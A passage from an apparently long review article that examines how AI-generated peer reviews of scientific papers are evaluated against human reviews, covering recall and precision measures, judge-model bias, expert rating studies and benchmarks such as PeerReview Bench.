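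Authors also tend to prefer reviews that recommend accepting their papers. Outside the padding trial, Goldberg and colleagues collected authors' ratings of the reviews of their own papers. Authors rated reviews that recommended rejection 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended acceptance, even when other people had rated the two about equally. That difference is more than twice the effect of the padding. This bias could easily lead authors to prefer AI reviews, because models tend to score papers higher than human reviewers do. In Baumann and colleagues' simulation, GPT-5.1 gave papers an average score of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, while the human reviewers gave 4.3. Li accepts that authors might also choose whichever review asks them to do less.

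### Preferences and missed problems

King and Worthington summarise two smaller comparisons from 2026 with opposing results. Zancanaro and colleagues gave two editors reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without saying which were AI-written. On five of the seven criteria, the editors scored the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones. Rajakumar and colleagues looked at 119 articles in *BMJ Open* and found that the human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied substantive points than ChatGPT.

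The two results may not conflict, because they come from different journals and models and measure different things. The cardiology editors rated whole reviews, and padding inflated ratings of that kind at NeurIPS. The *BMJ Open* comparison is about the points the reviewers raised, which is closer to coverage. The same set of model reviews could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

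Even an unbiased judge who compares two reviews can see only the problems that at least one of them raises, and without the manuscript often can't tell whether those problems are real. In the job-training example, the human reviewer objects that the trainees started with more schooling than the comparison group. A judge who has only the two reviews must take that on trust, and could reasonably prefer the list of 18 critiques because it deals with more of the paper.

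With the manuscript, the judge can check the schooling figures and find that the objection is sound and serious. But to learn what both reviewers missed, the judge would have to review the paper too, and would in effect be writing a reference list. An overall preference can therefore be some evidence of which review covers more, provided that the judge knows the paper and isn't swayed by length. It doesn't measure how much either review covers, because the judge can prefer one even when both miss the fatal flaw.

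Ratings do partly reflect a review's substance. Goldberg and colleagues describe a 1998 study in which researchers wrote a fictitious manuscript with known flaws, collected reviews of it and asked editors to rate those reviews. The ratings were somewhat correlated with the number of flaws each reviewer had reported, though this count did not weight flaws by importance.

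## Studies that match model critiques to everything human reviewers wrote

Padding can raise a review's rating but not its recall, so several groups have compared model and human reviews critique by critique, using everything the human reviewers wrote as the reference list.

In 2023, Liang and colleagues compared GPT-4's comments with those of human reviewers and found that roughly a third matched something an individual reviewer had written. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), Teo, Yamada and colleagues describe this overlap as comparable to that between two human reviewers, and note that Liang and colleagues' program truncated papers that were too long for the model. MARG (D'Arcy and colleagues, 2024) instead gave each chunk of the paper to a separate "worker" model, with a leader model to coordinate them and expert models for particular tasks.

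Other early evaluations compared the wording of whole reviews, which is a much less sensitive test. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) cites a check in which researchers scored reviews against human reviews of a different paper. BERTScore, a standard measure of text similarity, fell by less than three points. When Liang and colleagues similarly swapped feedback between papers, their matches almost disappeared.

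### The longest lists and the highest recall

Żurawicki and colleagues report the clearest case of volume and coverage rising together. Their coverage analysis uses about 200 papers from the 2025 rounds of ICLR and NeurIPS and 804 human reviews of them. Each of five models reviewed every paper once, from a single prompt that asked for weak points and told the model to be "comprehensive but fair".

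| Reviewer | Weaknesses per review | Recall | Precision (share that match) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.58 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.33 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| OpenReviewer | 6.25 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.93 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.06 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 10.22 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

Ranking the five models by recall gives the same order as ranking them by list length, except for Gemma. GPT-5 wrote the longest lists and had the highest recall. Its precision was also the highest, so by this measure its extra critiques were not filler. DeepSeek, the only model to list fewer weaknesses than the human reviewers, had the lowest recall.

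Żurawicki and colleagues also report that GPT-5 listed 2.90 times as many weaknesses as the humans. This looks inconsistent with the table because the figure is an average of ratios. For example, a human review with one weakness, compared with a GPT-5 review with ten, contributes a ratio of 10. Dividing GPT-5's average count by the human average gives 1.83. Averaging the ratios also gives DeepSeek a figure of 1.23, even though its lists were shorter than the human ones on average.

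Some of the variation in length among human reviews reflects differences between the papers. Human reviewers listed an average of 5.93 weaknesses for rejected papers and 5.24 for accepted ones, and GPT-5's lists differed by a similar amount. DeepSeek listed 4.36 for rejected papers and 4.30 for accepted ones, so readers can infer almost nothing from the length of its list about how much is wrong with a paper.

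### Could loose matching produce a recall of 0.93?

The judge model in this study was Gemma 3 12B, which was also one of the five reviewers. It read one human critique and one model critique at a time and answered yes or no: did one contain "at least one substantive piece of information" from the other? Kim and colleagues' rule is much stricter because it requires both critiques to make the same criticism of the same target. If a human writes that the second experiment has too few participants and lacks a control group, and a model writes that the second experiment has too few participants for its statistical test, the judge can answer yes even though the model's critique never mentions the control group.

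Żurawicki and colleagues had people check another of their classifiers, which detects whether a review engages with a paper's mathematics, and found that it was right 96.6% of the time. They do not describe a similar check of the judge that decided the matches.

One way to test the recall figures is to ask what they would be if the matches fell at random. Suppose the judge said yes to every pair of critiques with the same probability, whatever the critiques said. A model critique would then count as matched if it hit any of the human critiques, and a human critique would count as covered if any of the model's critiques hit it. Precision and recall would be linked by a simple formula:

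- Recall from random matches = 1 − (1 − precision)^(model critiques ÷ human critiques)

For GPT-5, this formula gives 1 − 0.24^(10.22/5.58), or 0.93, the same as the reported recall. For OpenReviewer, Gemma and Qwen, it gives 0.72, 0.76 and 0.80, compared with reported values of 0.73, 0.77 and 0.84. Only DeepSeek's reported recall, 0.70, is clearly higher than the formula's value, 0.61.

The recall figures add little to what we could have worked out from precision and the length of the lists. If GPT-5 had kept its precision and written only 4.33 critiques per review, as DeepSeek did, the formula would give it a recall of 0.67, slightly below DeepSeek's actual figure. The calculation doesn't show that the matches were random, because genuine matches could produce the same numbers. It also uses average list lengths, although the real ones vary a lot.

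The implied match rate is also high. To reproduce GPT-5's precision, the judge would have to accept about 23% of all pairs, or about 14% even if no critique matched more than one human point. Kim and colleagues' judge accepted only 7.5% of human–model pairs. A swap test like the one Liang and colleagues ran would show how many of GPT-5's matches remain when its critiques are replaced with those from its review of another paper.

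The length of the critiques probably matters too. The instructions were to keep each claim with its reasoning when splitting human reviews, but to split model reviews wherever the argument changed. GPT-5's critiques averaged about 255 characters, compared with about 172 for the human ones, although these instructions would be expected to make the model critiques shorter. The judge had more critiques from GPT-5 to compare with each human point, and each had more room to mention something relevant.

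Żurawicki and colleagues accept part of this argument. All five models listed more strengths than the human reviewers did, which they write inflates recall for strengths. They think list length doesn't explain recall for weaknesses, because three of the models listed fewer weaknesses than the humans or only modestly more. That reply doesn't apply to GPT-5, whose lists were nearly twice as long. It is also weak for the shorter lists, since a permissive judge also gives high recall to a reviewer with six or seven critiques.

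The ranking of the models is still believable, because recall also rose with volume under Kim and colleagues' stricter rule. But their longer lists reached only 42.3% recall, so GPT-5's 0.93 does not show that it misses only 7% of what human reviewers care about.

### What models mention more and less often than people

Recall treats all reference points alike, so some researchers have compared the subjects that models and humans criticise. In *Mind the Blind Spots* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025), for example, a language model labels each critique by its target, such as the method, the theory or the experiments, and by the aspect at fault, such as validity, clarity or novelty. A reviewer's focus distribution is the share of critiques under each label.

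The method compares two distributions p and q using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all labels. It is zero when the distributions are identical and increases as they differ more. Teo and colleagues rebuilt the method and applied it to newer models and to complete review systems, including their own, MLR. The table gives some of their results for weaknesses.

| Model or system | Divergence from humans: target | Divergence from humans: aspect |
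|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.054 | 0.441 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.108 | 0.491 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.116 | 0.091 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.047 | 0.090 |
| Liang and colleagues' system | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| MLR | 0.143 | 0.184 |

GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.1 criticised roughly the same parts of papers as human reviewers did, but for different reasons. Human reviewers put more weight on unclear writing and lack of novelty, while GPT-5.1 and MLR concentrated on whether the work was valid. Newer models do not consistently match human reviewers more closely. Of the systems Teo and colleagues tested, the one built by Liang and colleagues diverged least from human reviewers in the aspects it criticised.

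Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, derived themes from the critiques themselves. They took 300 ICLR 2026 papers, split equally among accepted talks, accepted posters and rejections, and matched the three groups by topic. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed every paper once, without web access. The researchers converted every weakness into an embedding and clustered the embeddings into 14 themes.

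Several major themes appeared in both the model and human critiques. The model critiques more often mentioned too few comparisons with baselines, the existing methods that a new one should beat. Human reviewers more often objected that the paper did not analyse how much computing the method needed. Choosing 14 themes was partly a judgement call, because one of the usual diagnostics showed no clear stopping point, and a different number might have split or merged these topics.

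Other results don't fit the pattern of models focusing on rigour and people on readability and cost. Phan and colleagues tested TreeReview, a system that breaks the review into a tree of questions, and found that 26.3% of its supporting arguments concerned clarity, compared with 9.5% for human reviewers. Models also differ in how often they address mathematics. In Żurawicki and colleagues' data, 43% of human reviews engaged with the paper's equations or formal results, compared with 76% of reviews by GPT-5 and 29% by DeepSeek.

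Differences in emphasis are also weaker evidence about coverage than they look, because the comparisons use each topic's share of the critiques, and a long list can give a topic a small share and still cover it well. Suppose a human lists 6 critiques, one of them about computing cost, and a model lists 18, two of them about computing cost. The topic makes up 11% of the model's critiques and 17% of the human's, even though the model makes more critiques about it.

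Similar emphasis in model and human reviews also proves little. If someone shuffled a model's reviews so that each paper received another paper's review, the overall focus distribution would stay the same, although almost none of the critiques would apply to their new papers. Focus distributions can show that a model habitually neglects a subject, but not whether it found the problems in a given paper.

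### Valid critiques that no human made

The main objection to all these designs is that human reviews don't list everything wrong with a paper. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Phan and colleagues, who collected reviews of 600 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and had a judge model check every alleged flaw against the paper. Of the flaws that human reviewers raised, 83.6% were each raised by only one reviewer. The judge accepted 94.2% of these as valid, close to the 96.4% it accepted of flaws that several reviewers raised.

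So a critique that nobody else made is usually no worse than one that several people made, at least in this judge's opinion. A second human reviewer would also fail to match most of the first reviewer's critiques. The lack of a match is therefore weak evidence that a model critique is wrong. Incomplete human reviews distort matching precision more than recall, because a real flaw that a human reviewer found and the model did not is still a miss.

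Phan and colleagues respond by building the reference list from every valid flaw that any human or model reviewer raised. They merge duplicates and have the judge label each flaw critical or minor. Each reviewer's recall is then the share of this list that the reviewer found.

One example is a paper about teaching language models to formulate planning problems, such as scheduling, as mathematics. Four human reviewers together raised 14 valid flaws. Reviewer2, a system that first writes questions about a paper and then answers them, raised another 14 with no overlap, so the combined list has 28. Half of the flaws the humans raised concerned the experiments, including the lack of any comparison with conventional solving software. Reviewer2 asked more about the limits of the method, such as whether it would work on problems with thousands of variables. Reviewer2's recall would be zero against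 the human list alone, but it is 50% against the combined list, the same as that of the four humans together.

The complete lack of overlap may be partly an artefact of unmerged duplicates, since Phan and colleagues do not mention merging them for this paper. In their other example, about a method for training neural networks, merging cut 52 entries to about 24. There, three humans raised 11 valid flaws and Reviewer2 raised 11, with 2 in common, so Reviewer2's recall is 18% against the human list and 55% against the combined list. The judge labelled all 20 valid flaws minor, so this model review broadened the coverage but added no serious flaws.

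Across all 600 papers, the results were as follows.

| Reviewer | Recall of critical flaws | Recall of minor flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Reviewer2 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| DeepReview | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| TreeReview | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| CycleReviewer | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| SEA | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Reviewer2 provides the best evidence here in favor of a long list of critiques. It raised the largest number of valid flaws, to which Phan and colleagues attribute its high recall, and it found twice the share of critical flaws that human reviews did. TreeReview found more of the minor flaws than human reviews did but fewer of the critical ones, so in a count that ignored severity, its extra minor flaws would partly make up for the critical ones it missed.

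Both results depend somewhat on the judge. When Phan and colleagues repeated the analysis on 150 papers with two other judge models, Reviewer2 still came first, but its critical recall was 0.43 and 0.45, compared with 0.37 and 0.32 for human reviews. TreeReview's weakness on critical flaws grew, and its advantage on minor ones held with one of the two judges.

Pooling also favours volume in a way that a human-only list does not. Suppose a reviewer has found m of the N flaws in the pooled list. If it then reports a valid flaw that nobody else raised, that flaw joins the list and the reviewer's recall rises from m/N to (m + 1)/(N + 1), while everyone else's falls slightly. A valid but trivial remark can therefore raise a reviewer's recall of minor flaws simply because it is new. Separating critical from minor flaws limits this effect, as long as the labels are right.

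The judge's labels are the study's weak point. Twenty experienced researchers checked them on 30 papers, and their agreement with the judge on severity was only fair, with a weighted kappa of 0.347 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The paper also reports that the experts and the judge were within one level of each other 100% of the time, but this was guaranteed because there were only two levels. They agreed on whether a flaw was valid 76.8% of the time. Phan and colleagues say that the judge tends not to reject flaws, especially generic ones, which helps any reviewer that produces many of them.

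Researchers who keep the human list as their standard answer the objection differently. Żurawicki and colleagues argue that a review can score well on objective scales and still differ sharply from how people review, and that this difference is worth measuring in its own right. Measuring it does not require a complete human list. Teo and colleagues also compare their system with human reviewers, but they treat its different focus as useful because it may add something to the human reviews. They test separately whether the system can find errors.

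Both positions are reasonable, but under either one, recall against a human list does not measure how well a model finds a paper's problems. The lists are still unranked, and they may not be entirely human work. Phan and colleagues cite estimates that language models gave some help with 17% to 21% of recent reviews at leading conferences, so a model that matches those reviews may partly be matching another model's output.

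### Why recall figures from different studies don't compare

The headline numbers measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that models went from matching a third of human comments in 2023 to matching nearly all of them.

| Study | What the percentage is a share of | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | The model's comments | One human reviewer | 31% to 39% |
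| Kim and colleagues | All human critiques | One model, at most five critiques | 27% |
| Żurawicki and colleagues | The critiques in a human review | One model, no limit | 70% to 93% |
| Phan and colleagues | Valid critical flaws from all reviewers | One model system, no limit | 20% to 64% |

The first row reports a form of precision, so it corresponds to GPT-5's precision of 0.76, not its recall of 0.93. The two precision figures are still not comparable, because the studies used different judges and defined a match differently.

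Scoring a model review against each human review separately should usually give a higher average than scoring it against a pooled list without duplicates. Separate scoring counts repeated comments more than once, and Liang and colleagues found that models match these more easily than comments made by one person. If three reviewers all complain about a missing baseline, a model that mentions it gets credit three times under separate scoring but only once on the pooled list. Żurawicki and colleagues appear to have used separate scoring, since most of their model statistics cover about 800 cases although each model reviewed only 200 papers.

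The size of a critique can matter more than either of these. In the job-training example, suppose the human reviewer wrote one sentence saying that the trainees started with more schooling than the comparison group and that a third of them dropped out. The model's review mentions only the dropouts. If the evaluator splits the sentence into two reference points, the model matches one of two. If the evaluator keeps the sentence whole and accepts any shared information as a match, the model matches one of one, and the score doesn't show that it missed the problem with the comparison group.

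## Studies in which experts rated or ranked the critiques

Judging which criticisms matter most, and whether an unmatched critique is right, requires an expert in the field who reads the critiques one at a time. In the largest such study, by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists rated 2,960 critiques. The Unjournal comparison by Klotzbücher and colleagues is much smaller and uses a short list of issues that the organisation's managers had already labelled by severity.

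### How the scientists rated each critique

Kim and colleagues chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*, across the physical, biological and health sciences. Every paper had published referee reports and a public copy of the manuscript from before review, so the models could read what the referees had read. The scientists worked only on papers in their own subfields and spent 469 hours in total.

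The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each ran as an agent that could open the manuscript, the supplementary files and the authors' code, run programs and search the web. The publishers' sites were blocked because the agents might have found the referee reports there. Their instructions were to give at most five critiques, most significant first, and to leave out minor points and anything they were unsure of. The models averaged 4.2 critiques per review. The human referees had no limit and averaged 8.8, and one wrote 72.

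The scientists rated each critique in up to three steps. They first decided whether its main point was correct and clearly stated, and were told to reject it if they had the slightest doubt. If it passed, they rated it significant, marginally significant (pointing out a typo, for example) or not significant, meaning that the review would be better without it. If it was at least marginally significant, they then decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A critique with the top mark at every step is called "fully positive". In the job-training example, the remark about the missing citation would probably be rated only marginally significant, even if it is correct.

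Because of this sequence, the significance ratings cover only the correct critiques. A reviewer who is often wrong can still score well on significance if the correct ones are important.

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated all 908 critiques. The two raters agreed on correctness for 85.8% of critiques, on evidence for 88.0% and on significance for only 59.9%. Raw agreement can be high by chance when most critiques get the same rating. Two people who each call 90% of critiques correct at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is low on all three scales (0.28 for correctness, 0.12 for evidence and 0.31 for significance). But kappa is known to understate agreement when one rating dominates, so Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. It gives 0.82 for correctness, 0.86 for evidence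 and 0.44 for significance.

The raw counts show how hard it is to agree on which critiques matter most. Both scientists considered 277 of the 908 critiques fully positive. They agreed that another 298 were correct but disagreed about their significance. Only one scientist rated the critiques for each of the other 55 papers, and a second might well have picked out a noticeably different set of important ones.

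### A higher share of good critiques, but fewer of them

The scientists also chose the best and worst human review of each paper, and Kim and colleagues compared the models with both.

| Reviewer | Correct | Fully positive | Critiques per review | Fully positive critiques per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% | 10.4 | 5.0 |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% | 7.6 | 2.2 |
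| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% | 4.2 | 2.2 |

The percentages are averages across papers. The last two columns are the study's totals divided by the number of times a scientist rated each kind of review.

GPT-5.2 had the highest share of fully positive critiques, 11.6 percentage points above the top-rated human's share in the paired comparison (95% interval 3.0 to 20.3). The other two models showed no statistically significant difference from the top-rated human, and all three models scored well above the lowest-rated human. The models' critiques were wrong more often than the top-rated human's, but their correct critiques were more often significant.

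Ranking the reviewers by the number of good critiques per review gives a different order. The top-rated human wrote about twice as many fully positive critiques as any of the models. The lowest-rated human wrote about as many as GPT-5.2 but needed 7.6 critiques per review to do so, compared with GPT-5.2's 4.1, so the author had more to read for the same benefit.

A reviewer with a higher share of significant critiques can still make fewer of them. In CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, a web summary of this research, the developers write that AI reviewers "raise more significant issues than even the top-rated human". Their evidence is a higher average significance rating per critique. But the top-rated human made about 5.2 correct and significant critiques per review, while GPT-5.2 made about 2.4.

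The limit of five explains part of both results. Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter bar for the AI reviewers, and it does restrict how many good critiques they can make. But it probably raises the share of their critiques that are good, because the models had to pick their most significant points while the referees wrote down whatever they noticed. Among correct critiques, 47% of those by the top-rated humans were only marginally significant or not significant, compared with 32% of those by GPT-5.2. If the referees had submitted only their best five, their share would presumably have risen too.

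The scientists also knew which reviews came from models. The final questionnaire called the models "AI reviewers", and their critiques had a fixed format of claims, quotations and comments. That format may explain why GPT-5.2 and Claude did slightly better than the best referees on evidence, since their prompt required them to quote the paper and the referees had no such rule.

When the scientists judged whole reviews, they were less impressed with the models than the shares suggest. They thought GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human in 48.6% of cases, Claude in 32.1% and Gemini in 30.3%. One possible reason is that the human reviews contained more good critiques.

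The scientists' written comments suggest another reason. The most common complaint (54 comments) was that a model lacked knowledge of what was normal in the field, and another 46 comments called a critique too harsh or outside the paper's scope. Claude criticized one agricultural ecology paper for making global projections with weak statistical models, which explained between 5% and 36% of the variance. Explaining 36% was impressive for that field, and the scientist replied, "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!"

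Claude had the numbers right but misjudged how much they mattered, so telling a model to list only significant problems does not guarantee that it will identify them correctly. Another 37 comments concerned more obvious errors, where a model wrongly reported that something was missing from a paper. But 45 comments praised the models' statistical and methodological rigour, and 28 praised them for checking the authors' code, which one scientist admitted rarely having time to do.

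### Half as many critiques, about the same coverage

A single AI reviewer covered 27.1% of a human reviewer's critiques, and a second human reviewer covered 25.8%. The AI review was less than half as long as the second human's. Based on average lengths, each AI critique was about twice as likely as each of the second human's to match any given critique by the first (roughly 7% against 3%). A longer list is also more likely to produce false matches, so any that remained after Kim and colleagues' correction would favour the human reviewer.

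The comparison is imprecise. The corrected match rate between critiques from two different humans is 3.4%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 7.7%. True matches between humans are so rare that a few errors by the judge model can change the rate a lot.

The similar coverage of AI and human reviewers also depends on the strict matching rule, under which the AI reviewers lead by about one percentage point. If two critiques only have to concern the same part of the paper, an AI reviewer covers 64.2% of a human's critiques and another human covers 43.8%, a gap of about 20 points. Under this looser rule, the three AI reviewers together covered 83.0% of the human critiques, compared with 46.3% under the strict rule.

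About 26% of the AI critiques matched no human critique. The scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, compared with 84.4% of the matched ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the correct critiques, 57.6% of the unmatched ones were highly significant, compared with 63.5% of the matched ones. Overall, 48.1% of the unmatched critiques were fully positive, compared with 54.8% of the matched ones and about the same share as for the top-rated human reviewer. The scientists' ratings directly support the argument that human reference lists are incomplete.

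One AI review per paper adds only about one good new critique for every two papers, since about a quarter of its 4.2 critiques are new and about half of those are fully positive. The difference in significance may also be larger than it looks. Each AI critique could have matched any of around 25 human critiques by accident, so the matched group probably includes some critiques that no human really made.

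**Mixed panels.** Kim and colleagues also used the ratings for the 53 papers with complete data to work out what an author would receive from different panels of three reviewers. They counted a critique as unique if no other reviewer on the panel had made it.

| Panel | Critiques | Fully positive | Fully positive and unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 humans | 25.8 | 11.2 | 3.9 |
| 2 humans, 1 AI | 21.4 | 9.9 | 3.9 |
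| 1 human, 2 AIs | 17.1 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| 3 AIs | 12.7 | 7.5 | 1.8 |

Replacing one human with a model shortened the combined list by 17% without reducing the number of good critiques that only one reviewer made. Replacing all three humans with models cut that number by more than half, mainly because the models repeated one another's critiques.

The last column leaves out repeated critiques, though, so a fatal flaw that all three reviewers point out isn't counted. If we instead count each repeated good critique once, and assume that two or three members of the panel made it, the AI panel made between 3.7 and 4.7 distinct good critiques per paper and the human panel between 6.3 and 7.6. The humans still found more, but they also wrote twice as many critiques.

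Trying to delete the weaker critiques afterwards also removed good ones. When GPT-5.4 removed every critique that it did not consider fully positive, the three humans' combined list shrank from 25.8 critiques to 11.8, and the number that were both good and unique fell from 3.9 to 1.9.

### How PeerReview Bench scores a list

Kim and colleagues turned the ratings into an automatic benchmark, PeerReview Bench, so that experts would not have to repeat the work for each new model. Its reference points are the human critiques that the scientists considered fully positive. Four of the 82 papers had none, and the other 78 have between 1 and 36 each, with an average of 10. If two referees made the same good point, the researchers kept both copies because they treat repetition as a sign of importance.

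A judge model, GPT-5.4, identifies which reference points a new review matches, and recall is the share matched. A second judge opens the paper's files and rates each critique on the scientists' three scales. Precision is the share of critiques that this judge rates fully positive.

The 164 pairs used to check the matching judge came from the study itself. The researchers got 94 non-matches by taking AI critiques that the scientists had said no other reviewer made and pairing them with other critiques, and they found the 70 matches by hand. Five other language models did about as well as GPT-5.4, with accuracies between 89.0% and 92.7%, while two methods that compared embeddings reached only 77.4% and 80.5%. The choice of language model therefore matters little, but all of these accuracies may overstate performance on ordinary critiques, because the non-matches started from critiques that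 a scientist had judged unique.

Judging precision is harder. Kim and colleagues tried three models as the judge, and these agreed with a scientist about significance 54% to 57% of the time, close to the 59.9% rate at which two scientists agreed with each other. But the models agreed with one another 85% to 89% of the time, which suggests that they share a standard that differs from the experts'. GPT-5.4's errors also tended to favour AI reviewers. Humans had written 29 of the 41 critiques that it rejected but both scientists considered correct, and models had written 10 of the 13 that it accepted but both scientists considered wrong.

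We can see the effect by comparing the judge's verdicts with the scientists' for the same three models.

| Model | Fully positive, according to scientists | Fully positive, according to the benchmark's judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The benchmark left out four papers and used a later version of the agent software, but these changes are unlikely to explain the 29-point gap for GPT-5.2. The judge's scores appear to be too high, and more so for some models than for others. Kim and colleagues advise caution when the judge and the reviewer come from the same family of models.

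### Two systems, one model, and a list four times as long

Kim and colleagues ran twelve models on the benchmark with a maximum of five critiques. The models' average list length ranged from 3.0 to 4.9 critiques, and those with longer lists generally had higher recall (correlation 0.81). Each additional critique was associated with about ten more percentage points of recall. Part of this may reflect ability, since a model that understands a paper better can both list more critiques and match more.

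They then compared their own review system with two public ones. OpenAIReview is an open-source program that prompts a model in several stages, and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer is a free service that runs on an undisclosed model. Multiplying the number of critiques by precision gives the number that the benchmark's judge considered good.

| System and model | Maximum | Critiques | Precision | Good critiques | Recall |
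|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' system, Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 4.73 | 71.47% | 3.4 | 39.00% |
| OpenAIReview, Claude Opus 4.7 | none | 18.64 | 57.57% | 10.7 | 40.98% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | none | 11.08 | 59.84% | 6.6 | 45.43% |
| Kim and colleagues' system, GPT-5.4 | 5 | 3.60 | 93.81% | 3.4 | 26.55% |
| Kim and colleagues' system, GPT-5.4 | 15 | 7.35 | 95.46% | 7.0 | 42.32% |

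The systems in the first two rows both used Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAIReview listed almost four times as many critiques as the other system and about seven more good ones per paper, but its recall was only two percentage points higher. With an average of ten reference points per paper, that is a difference of about 0.2 of a point. Even this small lead may be due to false matches, since a longer list has more chances of them and the benchmark does not correct recall for them.

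Most of the seven extra good critiques therefore did not cover additional points on the human experts' list. Some were probably valid and new, like many of the unmatched critiques that the scientists rated. Others may have repeated points already on the list, or matched human critiques that were too weak to become reference points. The judge may also have counted too many critiques as good, but if it inflated both systems' precision in the same proportion, OpenAIReview still made about three times as many good critiques.

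In the job-training example, this would be like starting with a list that mentions the dropouts but not the difference in schooling, and adding a dozen critiques, half of them sound, that don't mention schooling either. An author might be glad to have the sound ones, but someone who needed to know what the experts considered most important would have four times as much to read and learn almost nothing more about it.

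The comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of critiques, because the two systems also differ in other ways. The agent in Kim and colleagues' system can read supplementary files and code and search the web. It is also instructed to write critiques that are correct, significant and well supported, which are the qualities that the benchmark scores, and this may help explain why its short lists did well. Kim and colleagues counted each of OpenAIReview's feedback cards as one critique, but a card may cover a smaller point than one of their own system's critiques.

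GPT-5.4 is the counter-example, and its test was better controlled because only the maximum number of critiques changed. When that maximum rose from 5 to 15, the model listed about 3.6 more good critiques per paper, and recall rose by nearly 16 percentage points, or about 1.6 reference points. That is one more reference point for every two or three additional good critiques, compared with one for about every 35 in the Claude comparison. Kim and colleagues think the agent adds a critique only when it is confident that the critique is good. The original limit seems to have made it leave out issues the experts cared about.

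CMU Paper Reviewer's web summary mixes results from these settings. It gives a precision of 95.5% alongside an average of 4.7 critiques, but the precision is for GPT-5.4 with a maximum of 15 critiques, which listed 7.35 on average. The average of 4.7 is for Claude, whose precision was 71.5%.

The number of good critiques does not determine recall either. Limited to five critiques per paper, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each made about 3.4 good ones, but Claude's recall was 39.0% and GPT-5.4's was 26.6%. Either Claude's good critiques were closer to what human experts look for, or the judge rated GPT-5.4's critiques more leniently.

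The three systems in the benchmark with the longest lists, at about 7, 11 and 19 critiques, all had recall between 41% and 45%. The expert study suggests that models can find more. Its three AI reviewers together wrote 12.7 critiques per paper and covered 59.2% of the fully positive human critiques (95% interval 50.2% to 69.1%). The recall and coverage figures are calculated differently, since the benchmark's recall is uncorrected, but asking three different models for a few critiques each still seems to have covered more of the experts' points than asking one model for nineteen.

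### The Unjournal's list of prioritised issues

Klotzbücher and colleagues used the managers' condensed lists as reference points for 14 papers with detailed human critiques. The managers had therefore largely separated important points from minor ones before the model's list was scored.

GPT-5.2 Pro received each paper as a PDF with a single prompt, had no access to other sources, and returned a ranked list of key issues. The same model then scored how well this list captured each issue raised by humans, on a scale from 0% to 100%.

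An issue counts as covered if its score is at least 30%. The online supplement, *Results*, also defines a weighted version of coverage:

- Weighted coverage = average match score over all human issues, with unmatched issues counted as 0%

Suppose the managers' list for the job-training paper contains the three priority points. The model's review describes the dropout problem well and gets 90%. Its comment that the comparison group "could be described in more detail" gets 35% for the difference in schooling. Its slight mention of remembered wages gets 10%, which counts as a miss. Coverage is 2 out of 3, or 67%. Weighted coverage is (90 + 35 + 0) ÷ 3, or 42%. Unweighted coverage gives full credit for the schooling point, although the review never mentions that the trainees had more schooling.

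The weights in weighted coverage reflect the quality of the match, not the severity of the issue. In both versions, an issue labelled "Necessary" counts as much as one labelled "Unsure", so a model could miss every necessary issue on a long list and still score fairly well. The order in which the model ranked its own issues doesn't affect the scores either.

Coverage and precision varied widely between papers. The model found nearly all of the managers' issues on some papers, but on others it missed key concerns or raised issues that were not on the list. Klotzbücher and colleagues found more consistent agreement on numerical ratings, which they tested using a slightly older model, GPT-5 Pro, on 45 papers. After an adjustment for averaging several people's ratings, the model's overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the human ones, about the same as the 0.43 between two human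 evaluators. A model can therefore rate papers much as an expert does and still be unreliable at finding the problems that experts consider most important.

Precision is harder to interpret because the managers left issues they considered secondary off their lists. Low precision could mean that the model raised false or trivial issues, or that it raised a secondary issue that one of the evaluators had also raised. Secondary issues aren't errors, though they are unhelpful to an author who wants only the most important problems.

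These results are preliminary. Klotzbücher and colleagues ran each evaluation once, on papers that The Unjournal had selected for their importance to policy, and they acknowledge that a model judge may be too generous or too strict about matches. People are now checking the judge's decisions. Their early findings agree with the automatic scores, but until they finish, some of the variation between papers could come from the judge rather than the reviews.

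## Tests on texts with known errors

A reference list drawn from human reviews depends on who wrote the reviews. A researcher can avoid this by starting from a known error instead. The researcher can plant an error by changing a text and recording the change, or collect texts that their authors later withdrew and use the stated reason for the withdrawal. In both cases the reference list exists before anyone reviews the text.

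In the job-training example, a researcher could delete the sentence saying that a third of the trainees dropped out, but leave the smaller sample size in the results table. A reviewer who notices the missing trainees gets credit, whether or not any human referee would have mentioned them.

### What human reviewers find

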